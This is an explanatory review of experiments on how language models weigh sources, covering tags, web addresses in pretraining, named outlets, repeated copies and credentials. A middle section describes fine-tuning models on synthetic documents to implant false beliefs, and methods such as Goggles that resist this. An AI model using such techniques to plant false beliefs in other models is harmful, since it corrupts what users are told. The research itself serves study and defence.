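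They also trained a tiny language model from scratch to answer questions about lists of numbers, and an image model to read grids of handwritten digits. Both showed the effect, so it doesn't depend on what a model has learned from ordinary text. When the researchers gave the tiny model more practice questions about each alias, its accuracy could reach 99%, but the definitions stopped making any difference because the model could learn what it needed from the questions without using the source.

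Another result is harder to explain. In the second round, some definitions had a tag the model had never seen. When asked for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the tag that had always marked correct definitions. It did worse on the definitions with the new tag when the researchers combined the two rounds into one.

This makes it doubtful that a good record led the model to trust a source more than it would trust an unfamiliar one. The first round may mostly have taught it to learn less from the unreliable source. The online communities in Friedman and Resnick's model protect themselves by distrusting newcomers. This language model trusted new sources, so an unreliable source could have escaped its record by changing its tag.

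These results come from toy data. The definitions were only a few words long, one tag was usually far more reliable than the other, and the questions made each definition's accuracy fairly easy to check. A real newspaper publishes claims on thousands of topics, and most of those claims have no matching question elsewhere in the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the next step is to look for the effect in the data used to train real language models.

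*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o, after training on descriptions of three chatbots, could name one of them from examples of its replies. Two of the chatbots were invented by Berglund and colleagues for their earlier work. GPT-4o could name the German-speaking chatbot but had trouble naming the other two. The experiments did not vary the reliability of sources.

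### Credible names in larger models

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to testing hidden and named sources at scale. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model 25 times the size of Pythia-2.8B, to believe false claims, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents supporting it, including articles, textbooks and academic papers, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

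In one experiment, researchers rewrote the documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, and another to believable but fictional ones. A third removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. The model came to believe the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

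This result may differ from those for tags because the model could learn during fine-tuning how reliable each tag was. It could not learn this about the names in Slocum and colleagues' documents, because every document within a version supported the same claim. The famous names did have reputations from earlier training, though, so it is notable that these made no difference.

The number of documents may have hidden a small effect. Suppose each document is such weak evidence that it multiplies the odds of a claim by only 1.001. A reader who treats 40,000 of them as independent would multiply the odds by more than 10¹⁷, so it would hardly matter whether each source was slightly more or less credible. The documents were actually far from independent, because a language model had generated them all from a single description. Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually emerged between 2,000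 and 10,000 documents, so a test with fewer documents might be more sensitive to source names.

### Documents marked as false

A source label can also explicitly mark a document as unreliable. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to give language models a false belief. In another version, they also explained exactly which parts were false. Both warnings weakened the model's belief in obviously absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones.

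The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. But fine-tuning on them still changed its beliefs.

An instruction to pretend was better at preventing belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by stating that a set of claims was false and telling the model to act as if they were true. When they later removed this instruction, the model did not believe the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual beliefs. The same kind of instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but didn't always prevent it.

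Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found similar problems with Qwen3-8B. One set of training documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Penman trained models on documents like these, either as they were or with strong warnings at the beginning and end that the content was fictional. The table shows how often each model later identified the claims as fictional:

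| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Warnings before and after | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No warnings, with Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The warnings made no clear difference. The average was about 9% with warnings and 15% without, but the 30% figure for the "Dentist" documents is very uncertain.

Goggles, Penman's remedy, is a set of small networks that adjust the gradients while the model trains. Penman trained these networks to make a version of the model that learned from the documents answer like a version whose prompt labeled them as fictional. Goggles then worked on new documents, even without warnings in the text.

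A second version of Goggles taught models that the claims came from a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These models resisted the claims 90% to 99% of the time. A model can therefore learn a claim together with its source, though ordinary training on labelled documents often fails to teach this. But someone has to choose the label for each set of documents, and training Goggles for a single label and model took about 190 hours on high-end chips.

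Penman notes that models have no trouble with such warnings when they read them in a prompt. They do less well when the prompt gives a source's reliability as a number. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave the models Gemma and Qwen four-option multiple-choice questions, along with a predictor's answer and how often the predictor was right. A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its answer provides no evidence. If it is right 0% of the time, its answer should be ruled out. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's answer at 25%, and even at 0%. This experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what the models would have learned from training on the same predictor's record.

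A meaningless tag affected learning, even though a plain warning did not. Part of the explanation may be that the tag's effect was also small, and the model still learned something from the unreliable source. The training also differed in an important way. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first round, the tags helped the model predict answers in other documents, whereas in Slocum and colleagues' and Penman's experiments, the model could predict the rest of the training text just as well if it ignored the warnings.

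Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test that fits this explanation. They skipped the first round of training and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned more from the "is" definitions than from the "is not" definitions when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked for facts such as the person's country. The ordinary meaning of "not" affected what the model later inferred less than a random tag that had previously marked unreliable definitions.

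Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Penman first trained a model on examples where documents with a warning turned out to be wrong. Warnings might work better after such training, but until someone tests this, developers who include unreliable documents in training data shouldn't assume that labelling them unreliable will stop a model from believing them.

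## What web addresses added in pretraining change

The fine-tuning experiments started with pretrained models. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers normally discard a document's web address, author and date before pretraining and keep only the text.

Most language models have therefore learned mainly from text whose sources were hidden. Bylines, quotations and phrases such as "according to" still provide some names, but the model gets no consistent label showing which documents came from the same place. Since 2024, several research groups have put such labels back and measured the effects.

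### Marking the useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. They estimated how many bits of this information a model had stored. When the training data covered each person 100 times and contained nothing else, the model stored about one bit per parameter.

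They then added junk. Useful biographies made up one eighth of the text, and the rest described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared twice. The model still met each useful person 100 times, but it stored up to 20 times less about them. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography recovered much of the loss:

| Training text | Times the model met each useful person | Capacity for useful facts, compared with no junk |
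|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Junk, no mark | 100 | about 5% |
| Junk, no mark | 300 | about 33% |
| Junk, no mark | 1,000 | about 77% |
| Junk, useful text marked | 100 | about 50% |
| Junk, useful text marked | 300 | about 100% |

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The model can detect during training which labels go with text worth learning, so nobody has to specify which sites are good.

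However, the useful biographies were no truer than the junk. The only difference was that their facts came up again, so remembering them helped the model predict later text. When the junk came from a pool of just 1,000 people, its facts also repeated constantly, and it did no harm even without a token. The model therefore learned from the token which text was useful to memorise, not which text was true. A label would presumably also benefit a site that kept repeating the same false claims.

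### Addresses on real web pages

In January 2025, Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their example is pages about Apple's Tim Cook, which range from biographies to a joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Ordinary pretraining treats these pages alike.

The MeCo method puts the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model reads the address but isn't trained to predict it. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents without addresses.

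The cooldown is necessary because people rarely put a web address before a question, and a model that has always seen an address does badly without one. These average scores on ten standard tests show the effect. All the models had 1.6 billion parameters and took the tests without an address. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

| Pretraining | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
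| No addresses | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| No addresses | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Address on every document | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| Address on 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| MeCo: addresses first, then none | 160 billion | 56.7 |

MeCo matched ordinary training that used 50% more text. The one-point gain is small, and Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once. But they also found gains in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three collections of web text. The effect varied between tests, with scores rising by 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a science test, and falling by 1.6 points on a test about social situations.

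### Names, pseudonyms and topics

Gao and colleagues also replaced each domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", which stayed the same for every page from that site. The average score was 55.7 with hidden sources and 56.7 with either pseudonyms or real names. The model didn't need to recognize names such as "Wikipedia" to get this one-point gain.

A model can learn a site's track record under a pseudonym, so this result fits the idea that it learns which sites deserve attention. Gao and colleagues consider that explanation, but also suggest an alternative, that labels simply help the model organise a large and varied collection of text without knowing which groups are good.

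Another of their tests favours the second explanation. They had a language model write a short topic for each document, such as "technology leader biography", and used the topics instead of addresses. The average was 56.6, almost the same as with addresses, although a topic doesn't identify a source. Writing the topics took about as much computing time as training the model, so they don't recommend the method for practical use.

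### Choosing an address for the prompt

Putting an address in the prompt also changes the output of a model trained with addresses. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of the anonymous message board 4chan, and 60.9% with that of the trivia site Fact Monster. When Gao and colleagues chose an address to suit each of their ten tests, the MeCo model's average rose by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by 0.1. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made both models' writing less toxic, and the effect was larger for MeCo.

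Some of the chosen addresses were invented, such as www.factquizmaster.com. An invented site has no track record, so any effect it has must come from the words in its name.

These results depend on both training and prompting, and they don't show that the model trusts Fact Monster more than 4chan. The address comes before the model's own answer rather than before a claim the model has to evaluate, so a model that answers worse after 4chan's address may just be predicting what someone on 4chan would write.

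A respectable address doesn't guarantee true statements either. Fan and colleagues gave a model trained with addresses the opening "Paris is known for" and amplified an address's influence on the continuation. The address changed the subject and tone. With Reddit's address, the model wrote about food, fashion, nightlife and cinema. With the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, it credited Paris with the discoveries of insulin and X-rays, which were made in Toronto and Würzburg.

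### Which labels speed up training

In May 2025, Fan and colleagues compared web addresses with other labels by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Nine in ten documents had a label, and the unlabelled ones were mixed in throughout training. The model that saw full web addresses took 60 billion tokens to reach the final score of a model trained without labels. Neither a rating of the page's educational quality nor a label for its topic and format gave this speed-up.

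The quality ratings may have been too crude to help. The collection had already excluded pages rated below 3 out of 5, so only three ratings were left. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, November 2025) used the same setup with more detailed labels. Quality scores were two-digit numbers from 25 to 50, and a language model described each page's topic and format in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list. The model trained with detailed quality scores also matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens, and the one trained with detailed topics did so after 80 billion.

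| Label before each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality, detailed | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, detailed | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Domain name only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the address after the domain | 46.9 |
| Five meaningless tokens, the same every time | 47.1 |

In the address of a Wikipedia article, "en.wikipedia.org" identifies the source and the rest usually gives the title. Fan and colleagues found that the part after the domain name works like a brief summary and lets the model copy words from the address when it predicts the page. Full addresses produced a one-point gain, while domain names alone produced only half of that. But Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between domain names and full addresses.

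The five meaningless tokens are another reason for caution. They were identical on every document, so they carried no information about the source, yet the model trained with them scored within 0.1 points of the one trained with domain names. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, and they suggest that it used them to track quality on its own. Some of the benefit of a source label may therefore come from giving the model somewhere to store its own estimate of a document's quality.

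Giving the model both the address and the detailed quality score sped up early training, but the final result was about the same as with no labels. MeCo also did no better than ordinary training in the May comparison. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in text, models or testing software may explain why they couldn't reproduce its gain. They did find that full addresses helped in their own setup, so there is better evidence for using addresses than for MeCo's particular schedule.

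Fan and colleagues also tried putting labels after the document, where the model had to predict them from the text. Detailed topics worked as well there as at the start, but the average with addresses was only 46.8. In the fine-tuning experiments with random tags, by contrast, a tag at the end had little or no effect. Predicting a label at the end of a page can still teach the model to distinguish one kind of page from another, even though the label comes too late to affect how the model processes that page.

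### What a model can lose when it sees the label

If a label always shows what kind of text is coming, a model has less need to learn to infer this from the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this with an artificial language in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (April 2025).

Each string in this language begins as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three new symbols, further rules replace each of those, and so on for five rounds. Each round uses one of two sets of rules, which gives 32 hidden types of string. A full label lists which set each round used.

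The researchers pretrained one model without labels. The others saw one, three or all five parts of the label on half of their training strings, and blanks on the rest. The models then had to complete new strings from their first few symbols, with no label. The table shows how often the completed string followed the rules:

| Parts of the label shown in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
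|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With longer prompts, the models that had seen one or three parts of the label usually did better than the model that had seen none. But when the prompt had only five symbols, the models that had seen three or five parts did very badly. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify a string's hidden type from a model's internal activity. For the three-part and five-part models, the classifiers did no better than chance after five symbols, but the gap with the unlabelled model had mostly closed after 50 or 100.

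Higuchi and colleagues explain the trade-off by dividing the task in two. The model has to infer the type of text from the prompt and then continue in a way that suits that type. In a simplified form:

**chance of a good continuation = chance of inferring the right type × success with the right type + chance of inferring the wrong type × success with the wrong type**

Suppose the pages about Tim Cook are half biographies and half jokes, and a model has to continue a biography. A model trained with labels has learned more about how each type goes on, but it is worse at telling them apart from a few words:

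| Prompt and training | Infers the right type | Success if right | Success if wrong | Good continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, no labels in training | 80% | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| Short prompt, labels in training | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Long prompt, no labels in training | 95% | 70% | 10% | 67% |
| Long prompt, labels in training | 95% | 90% | 10% | 86% |

With a short prompt, the label-trained model's better knowledge of biographies doesn't make up for its being worse at identifying what kind of text it has been given. With a long prompt, it is no longer worse at this, and its knowledge of biographies is still better. If the prompt included the label, the model would succeed 90% of the time.

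This explanation may be incomplete. When Higuchi and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the next symbol without a label, they found almost no difference, even near the start of a string. An 81-percentage-point difference in how the models complete strings is surprising when their predictions are so similar. Small errors can build up as a model continues from its own output, but the paper doesn't show that this caused the gap.

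The pattern is milder with real web text. When Fan and colleagues put five worked examples before each test question, the model trained on full addresses averaged 47.8 and the ordinary model 46.7. Without the examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7, so the model trained on addresses lost most of its advantage but still did no worse on average than the ordinary model.

Given enough text, models trained with addresses may even be better at recognising a source than models trained without them. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article, based on a model's internal activity over up to the first 100 tokens of the article. The classifiers did better with the model trained on addresses than with the ordinary one, although the test included no addresses. Removing the address from a long prompt may therefore not stop a model trained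 with addresses from recognising the source.

### Test scores and beliefs

Most of these experiments measure how quickly a model learns and how well it does on standard tests, not which sources it trusts. A higher average score on science and everyday knowledge could have many causes other than trust in particular sources. Suppose an encyclopedia says that a bridge opened in 1932, and a message board says 1934. If addresses in pretraining teach a model to trust the encyclopedia, it should answer 1932 more often than a model trained on the same two pages without addresses. Swapping the addresses in training should move its answer towards 1934.

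Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing this. In April, Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, took the published MeCo model and continued its pretraining with a label on each document that described its source, its kind of content and how long its information would stay valid. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with different labels in the prompt:

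| Source in the prompt | Kind of content | How long it stays valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x.com | Opinion | Briefly | 34.75 |
| 4chan.org | Opinion | Briefly | 35.07 |
| reddit.com | Discussion | Briefly | 35.35 |
| No label | – | – | 36.61 |
| Official documentation | Instructional | Long-term | 37.89 |
| Official FAQ | Instructional | Long-term | 40.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model has learned which sources tend to be reliable. But the social media labels also describe opinion or discussion that soon goes out of date, while the official ones describe lasting instructions. When only the source changes, the difference is 0.3 points between x.com and 4chan, and 2.5 points between the two official sources, an FAQ and official documentation. The larger gap may not reflect reliability, since an FAQ isn't obviously more reliable than official documentation but does look more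 like a test made of questions and answers.

The source also mattered little in training. When Li and colleagues removed only the source from the three-part labels, the model's average over ten tests fell only slightly, from 53.48 to 53.43. As with Fact Monster and 4chan, the label in the prompt indicated what kind of page to continue, so the test can't show which of two conflicting pages the model would have relied on.

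The other study does test which of two answers a model chooses. For *MAPLE* (January 2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos pretrained models on news articles, either with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They asked each question twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model preferred the correct local answer both times.

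Both groups of models got the same information about the country in the prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of training. Labels in pretraining raised the rate of switching from 6.0% to 7.8% in models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% in models with 3 billion. Most of the switching happened even without labels in training, as long as the country was in the prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gain.

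This is evidence that source labels in pretraining can change which answer a model gives, but not that they change which sources it trusts. Both answers are correct somewhere, and the label helps the model tell which one applies. A model could learn to do this perfectly without learning whether an encyclopedia is more reliable than a message board. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the same design for other labels, including dates and types of source.

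The earlier experiments with conflicting claims leave the same gap, because none of them tested which claim a model says is true after pretraining on conflicting claims with web addresses added. Krestnikov used no source labels, Schuster and colleagues changed only prompts, and Berglund and colleagues worked with fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

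## Which named sources win when documents disagree

Even without web addresses, pretraining text contains a lot of information about newspapers, governments, journals and shops, and a model may learn from it to trust some of them more than others. Researchers can test for this by giving a trained model documents that disagree and changing only the source names attached to them. Most of these experiments change only the prompt, so they show which sources a model trusts after training, but not how training produced that trust.

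### Invented facts from invented sources

Schuster and colleagues used 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things so that no model could settle a disagreement from memory. They changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 conflicting pairs. For example, a model has to choose between two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim that differ only in her birth date, which is 15 October 1986 in one and 14 August 1987 in the other. The 13 models tested are all open, have 3 to 72 billion parameters, and are well behind today's leading systems.

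They measure the effect of the sources by subtraction:

**source preference = probability of an answer with sources − probability of the same answer without sources**

Suppose the 1986 date comes from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the 1987 date from a social media user. Many models favour whichever table comes first, so each pair appears in both orders. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

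| Order | Probability of 1986 without sources | With sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry's table first | 60% | 72% | +12 points |
| Registry's table second | 40% | 56% | +16 points |
| Average | 50% | 64% | +14 points |

The subtraction removes the model's bias toward the first table. A probability of 64% means odds of about 1.8 to 1, so this model in effect gives the registry's support about 1.8 times the weight of the user's.

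The measure detects shifts too small to change an answer, but it can understate how much a model trusts a source. If a model already gives the first table 95%, adding a good source to that table can raise the figure by at most 5 points. Models that favoured one position more strongly did tend to show weaker source preferences.

### The ranking

Across the 13 models, government agencies were the most preferred source and newspapers the second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". Some of that preference probably came from the phrase itself. When Schuster and colleagues left it out, the preference for institutions shrank, and only some models still preferred a table that named an individual to one with no source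 listed.

Models also favoured more popular sources. They preferred newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 or more over those with 5,000 or less, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check that the models weren't simply responding to large numbers, the researchers presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers instead, and the preference disappeared. A source's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

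The ranking of sources was consistent, but the gaps between them were sometimes small. Gemma-3-4B preferred a government agency over no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4 points. Starting from even odds, a 3.4-point shift gives odds of about 1.15 to 1.

Government agencies may also have ranked first partly because they were relevant. The researchers matched each agency to its subject, such as a civil registry for a person, but did not match the newspapers or individuals. A registry is a particularly good source for a birth date but not for eye colour, and the averages include both kinds of fact.

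When asked directly which source was more credible, models favored the same source as in the conflict test, but significantly more strongly, in 139 of 195 comparisons. In another 38, they significantly favored one source in the conflict test and the other when asked directly.

When two dates are equally plausible and neither has a source, the best answer is that the question can't be settled. When Schuster and colleagues offered that option, Qwen2.5-32B gave it a probability of 59%, but eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10%.

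### The same table twice

The researchers then set one government table against different kinds of support from social media. The last column shows how much each arrangement changed the source preference, compared with one social media table against one government table:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change |
|---|---|
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
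| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two arrangements, every model favoured the social media answer. In the third, the models kept their preference for the government.

Repeating the first user's table changed the models' preference by about 30 points, while adding a second user changed it by only 4 to 6. This is almost the opposite of what should happen under the independent-witness argument, where a second user adds some support and a repeated table adds none.

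The small effect of the second name may be reasonable, because the two users' tables were identical in every entry and one user might have copied the other. But treating a repeated table as new evidence is clearly a mistake.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let "simple repetition" influence them. This reduced the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model went back to its original ranking.

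Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested repetition without a conflict. Their models judged whether a claim about an invented person was true, based on reports from one or more outlets. All 80 claims were false, and these are the shares that each model accepted:

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
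| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three copies from three invented outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 50% |
| Three different wordings from three invented outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three copies from three invented outlets, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the table shows how much the reports influenced them, not how well they detected false claims.

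Copies persuaded Llama 3.2 only when they came from different outlets, although the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was among the models that preferred a repeated table from a single user. The effect of repetition therefore depends on the task as well as the model. Famous names didn't help, and they made phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less likely to accept identical copies, perhaps because identical text from three rival news organisations looks suspicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro also overreacted to the note. It accepted 64% of claims from a single report and none from the copies, even though three copies of one story are worth about as much as one report.

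The strongest recent models can combine related reports almost perfectly if the prompt explains how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources. The prompt stated how often a report was right and how closely the reports from one source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly every case. When a source's three reports were certain to agree, and so should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9. Two older open models counted them as about 3.4 and 5.5.

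Real documents rarely come with such an explanation. Given exact figures for dependence, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 cases. When Shao and colleagues replaced those figures with a verbal description, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that identify two reports as coming from the same medical trial but still count the second as independent support.

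### Training a model to ignore copies

Since prompting didn't remove the repetition effect, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B. They used a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and gave it each conflict without repetition. They gave the model being fine-tuned the same conflict, sometimes with one table repeated, and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities either way.

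Suppose the teacher model assigns the registry's date a probability of 64%, but repeating the user's table lowers the other model's probability for that date to 35%. Training pushes it back towards 64%, without anyone having to specify which date is right or which source deserves more trust.

The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, while the test used new facts from government agencies and social media users. These are the results, in points:

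| Conflict | Effect of repetition: before → after | Preference for the government without repetition: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first conflict and 78.3% in the second. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for a government agency over no source, while its small preference for government over social media more than doubled. The trained model also received a prompt to consider credibility, so the training may not account for all of these changes. The method copies whatever trust the teacher has, so it would also preserve a mistaken ranking.

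Metales and colleagues tested the effect of repetition in a simulation where a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept training on claims from a stream of news. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy of a lie, and 83% when it accepted each lie only once. But accepted claims came up again in later training, so even the lies it accepted only once were repeated.

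Repetition did more harm when another model judged which claims to accept. Showing the judge only one report from each group of detected copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on which model was the judge. This didn't help with reworded copies, because the text-matching software couldn't detect them.

### Real newspapers, journals and shops

When sources have real names, a model can also draw on what it has learned about each organisation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models on news outlets, academic journals and conferences, and online shops. In the controlled tests, a model chose between two news stories or two research papers with the same meaning, or two listings of the same product, while the researchers varied the names attached to them.

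Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed on how to rank the sources. The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Their choices seem to depend more on a source's competence in the subject than on its fame.

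But when two papers are equally good and a model always gives its most probable answer, even a slight preference can decide every choice, so a figure such as 96% doesn't show how strong the preference is. Khan and colleagues therefore needed a test in which the content differed too.

Researchers took real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that pairs articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and asked each model to choose the article with the best journalistic standards. Adding the outlets' names substantially changed the choices of the larger models, which favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices tended to follow the names, so models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. The models also tended to pass over right-leaning articles because of their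 content, and the names strengthened this tendency.

Telling the models to ignore any "preconceived notions about certain news sources" made little difference and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. But prompts worked when Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. A model can follow that instruction by comparing prices in the prompt. Ignoring a name may be much harder, because the model would have to work out what it would have chosen without the name.

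### Preferred shops with worse products

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 newer and older models as they searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. It first identified which websites each model preferred when two items met the same requirements. It then examined pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them.

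When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference between them. These figures are medians across models and types of search.

The names explain only part of this. A site's listings might be more detailed or attractive in ways the requirements didn't capture, which would make the site look preferred and also help its worse items win. Hiding the names and web addresses narrowed the gap between preferred and avoided sites by about 12 points but didn't close it. Swapping the labels isolates the effect of the name. The same shopping item was chosen 19 to 65 points more often under a preferred site's name, and the effects were smaller for hotels and papers.

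Names seem to matter less when the prompt gives clear facts about quality. In one test in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a model chose between a real brand with worse specifications and an invented brand with better ones. It recommended the real brand only 1.7–4.6% of the time, so the brand worked mainly as a tie-breaker. But *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that the same product page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one, and that rewriting the page to appeal to AI search didn't close the gap.

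Models may use a name to fill in missing facts. Song and colleagues saw models justify a choice by saying that a shop usually had low prices when the listing gave no price. When both listings showed the same suitable price, five models chose the preferred shop 3 to 28 points less often. Telling them that the shop had nothing to do with the price had almost no effect, just as telling models to disregard a news outlet's name did little. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the figure by 7 to 23 points.

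Song and colleagues also provide rare evidence of how training can create such preferences. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from invented shops, rewarding them for choosing the better product. Later, when two products were equally good, the models chose a shop 70–75% of the time if its name had been on the better product in 80% of training pairs, 25–29% of the time if it had been on the better product in 20%, and about half the time if the pairs had been balanced.

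The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut, even though the rewards depended only on the products. Balanced training also removed most of an existing preference for Amazon. The models chose Amazon over three rivals 54–63% of the time before this training and 50–52% afterwards.

Real preferences may have other causes. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text, but the counts didn't explain the models' rankings. They also compared two models built from the same pretrained Llama base. The ordinary instruction-following version had strong preferences between news outlets, while the version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had weak ones. Later training can therefore change a preference.

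### When a preference is a mistake

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether these preferences are desirable. A real publisher's name can be good evidence. As with the two websites that disagreed about how many people an agency had removed, a model that can't check the facts should favour the source that is right more often, but only as strongly as the difference in reliability justifies. To tell whether a model trusts a publisher too much, researchers would need to know how often the publisher is right about the kind of claim in question. The AllSides test has no correct choice of article, so it can't provide that information. It shows that names influence the models, but it doesn't show that the models choose worse journalism as a result.

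The shopping results are easier to judge. A model that chooses a worse product only because of the shop's name has failed the user, unless the shop offers something the listing doesn't show, such as easier returns. A preference can also be inconsistent. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other sources 80% of the time when given its name, but only 53% when given its X handle.

An invented newspaper has no track record, so its credibility can only be presumed from that of newspapers in general. That may be reasonable on average, but it can be wrong for a particular source or subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A ranking that always puts newspapers above individuals would get this case wrong.

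The preference for newspaper-like names is also easy to exploit, because anyone can give a new website a name like "Melvidra News Press". These language models trusted a newcomer more than an ordinary person simply because its name sounded like a newspaper's, whereas the communities in Friedman and Resnick's model are wary of newcomers.

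## How often a credential makes a model accept a wrong answer

Researchers can more easily tell whether a model trusts a source too much when they know the correct answer. They can then count how often a credential makes the model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Fewer experiments count how often a credential makes the model correct a mistake.

### A verified source and an expert user

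Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with and without a short note endorsing a wrong answer. One note began "According to the verified source, the answer is". Another, written as the user, began "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". Both notes gave the same wrong answer. The study changed only the prompts, not the models' training.

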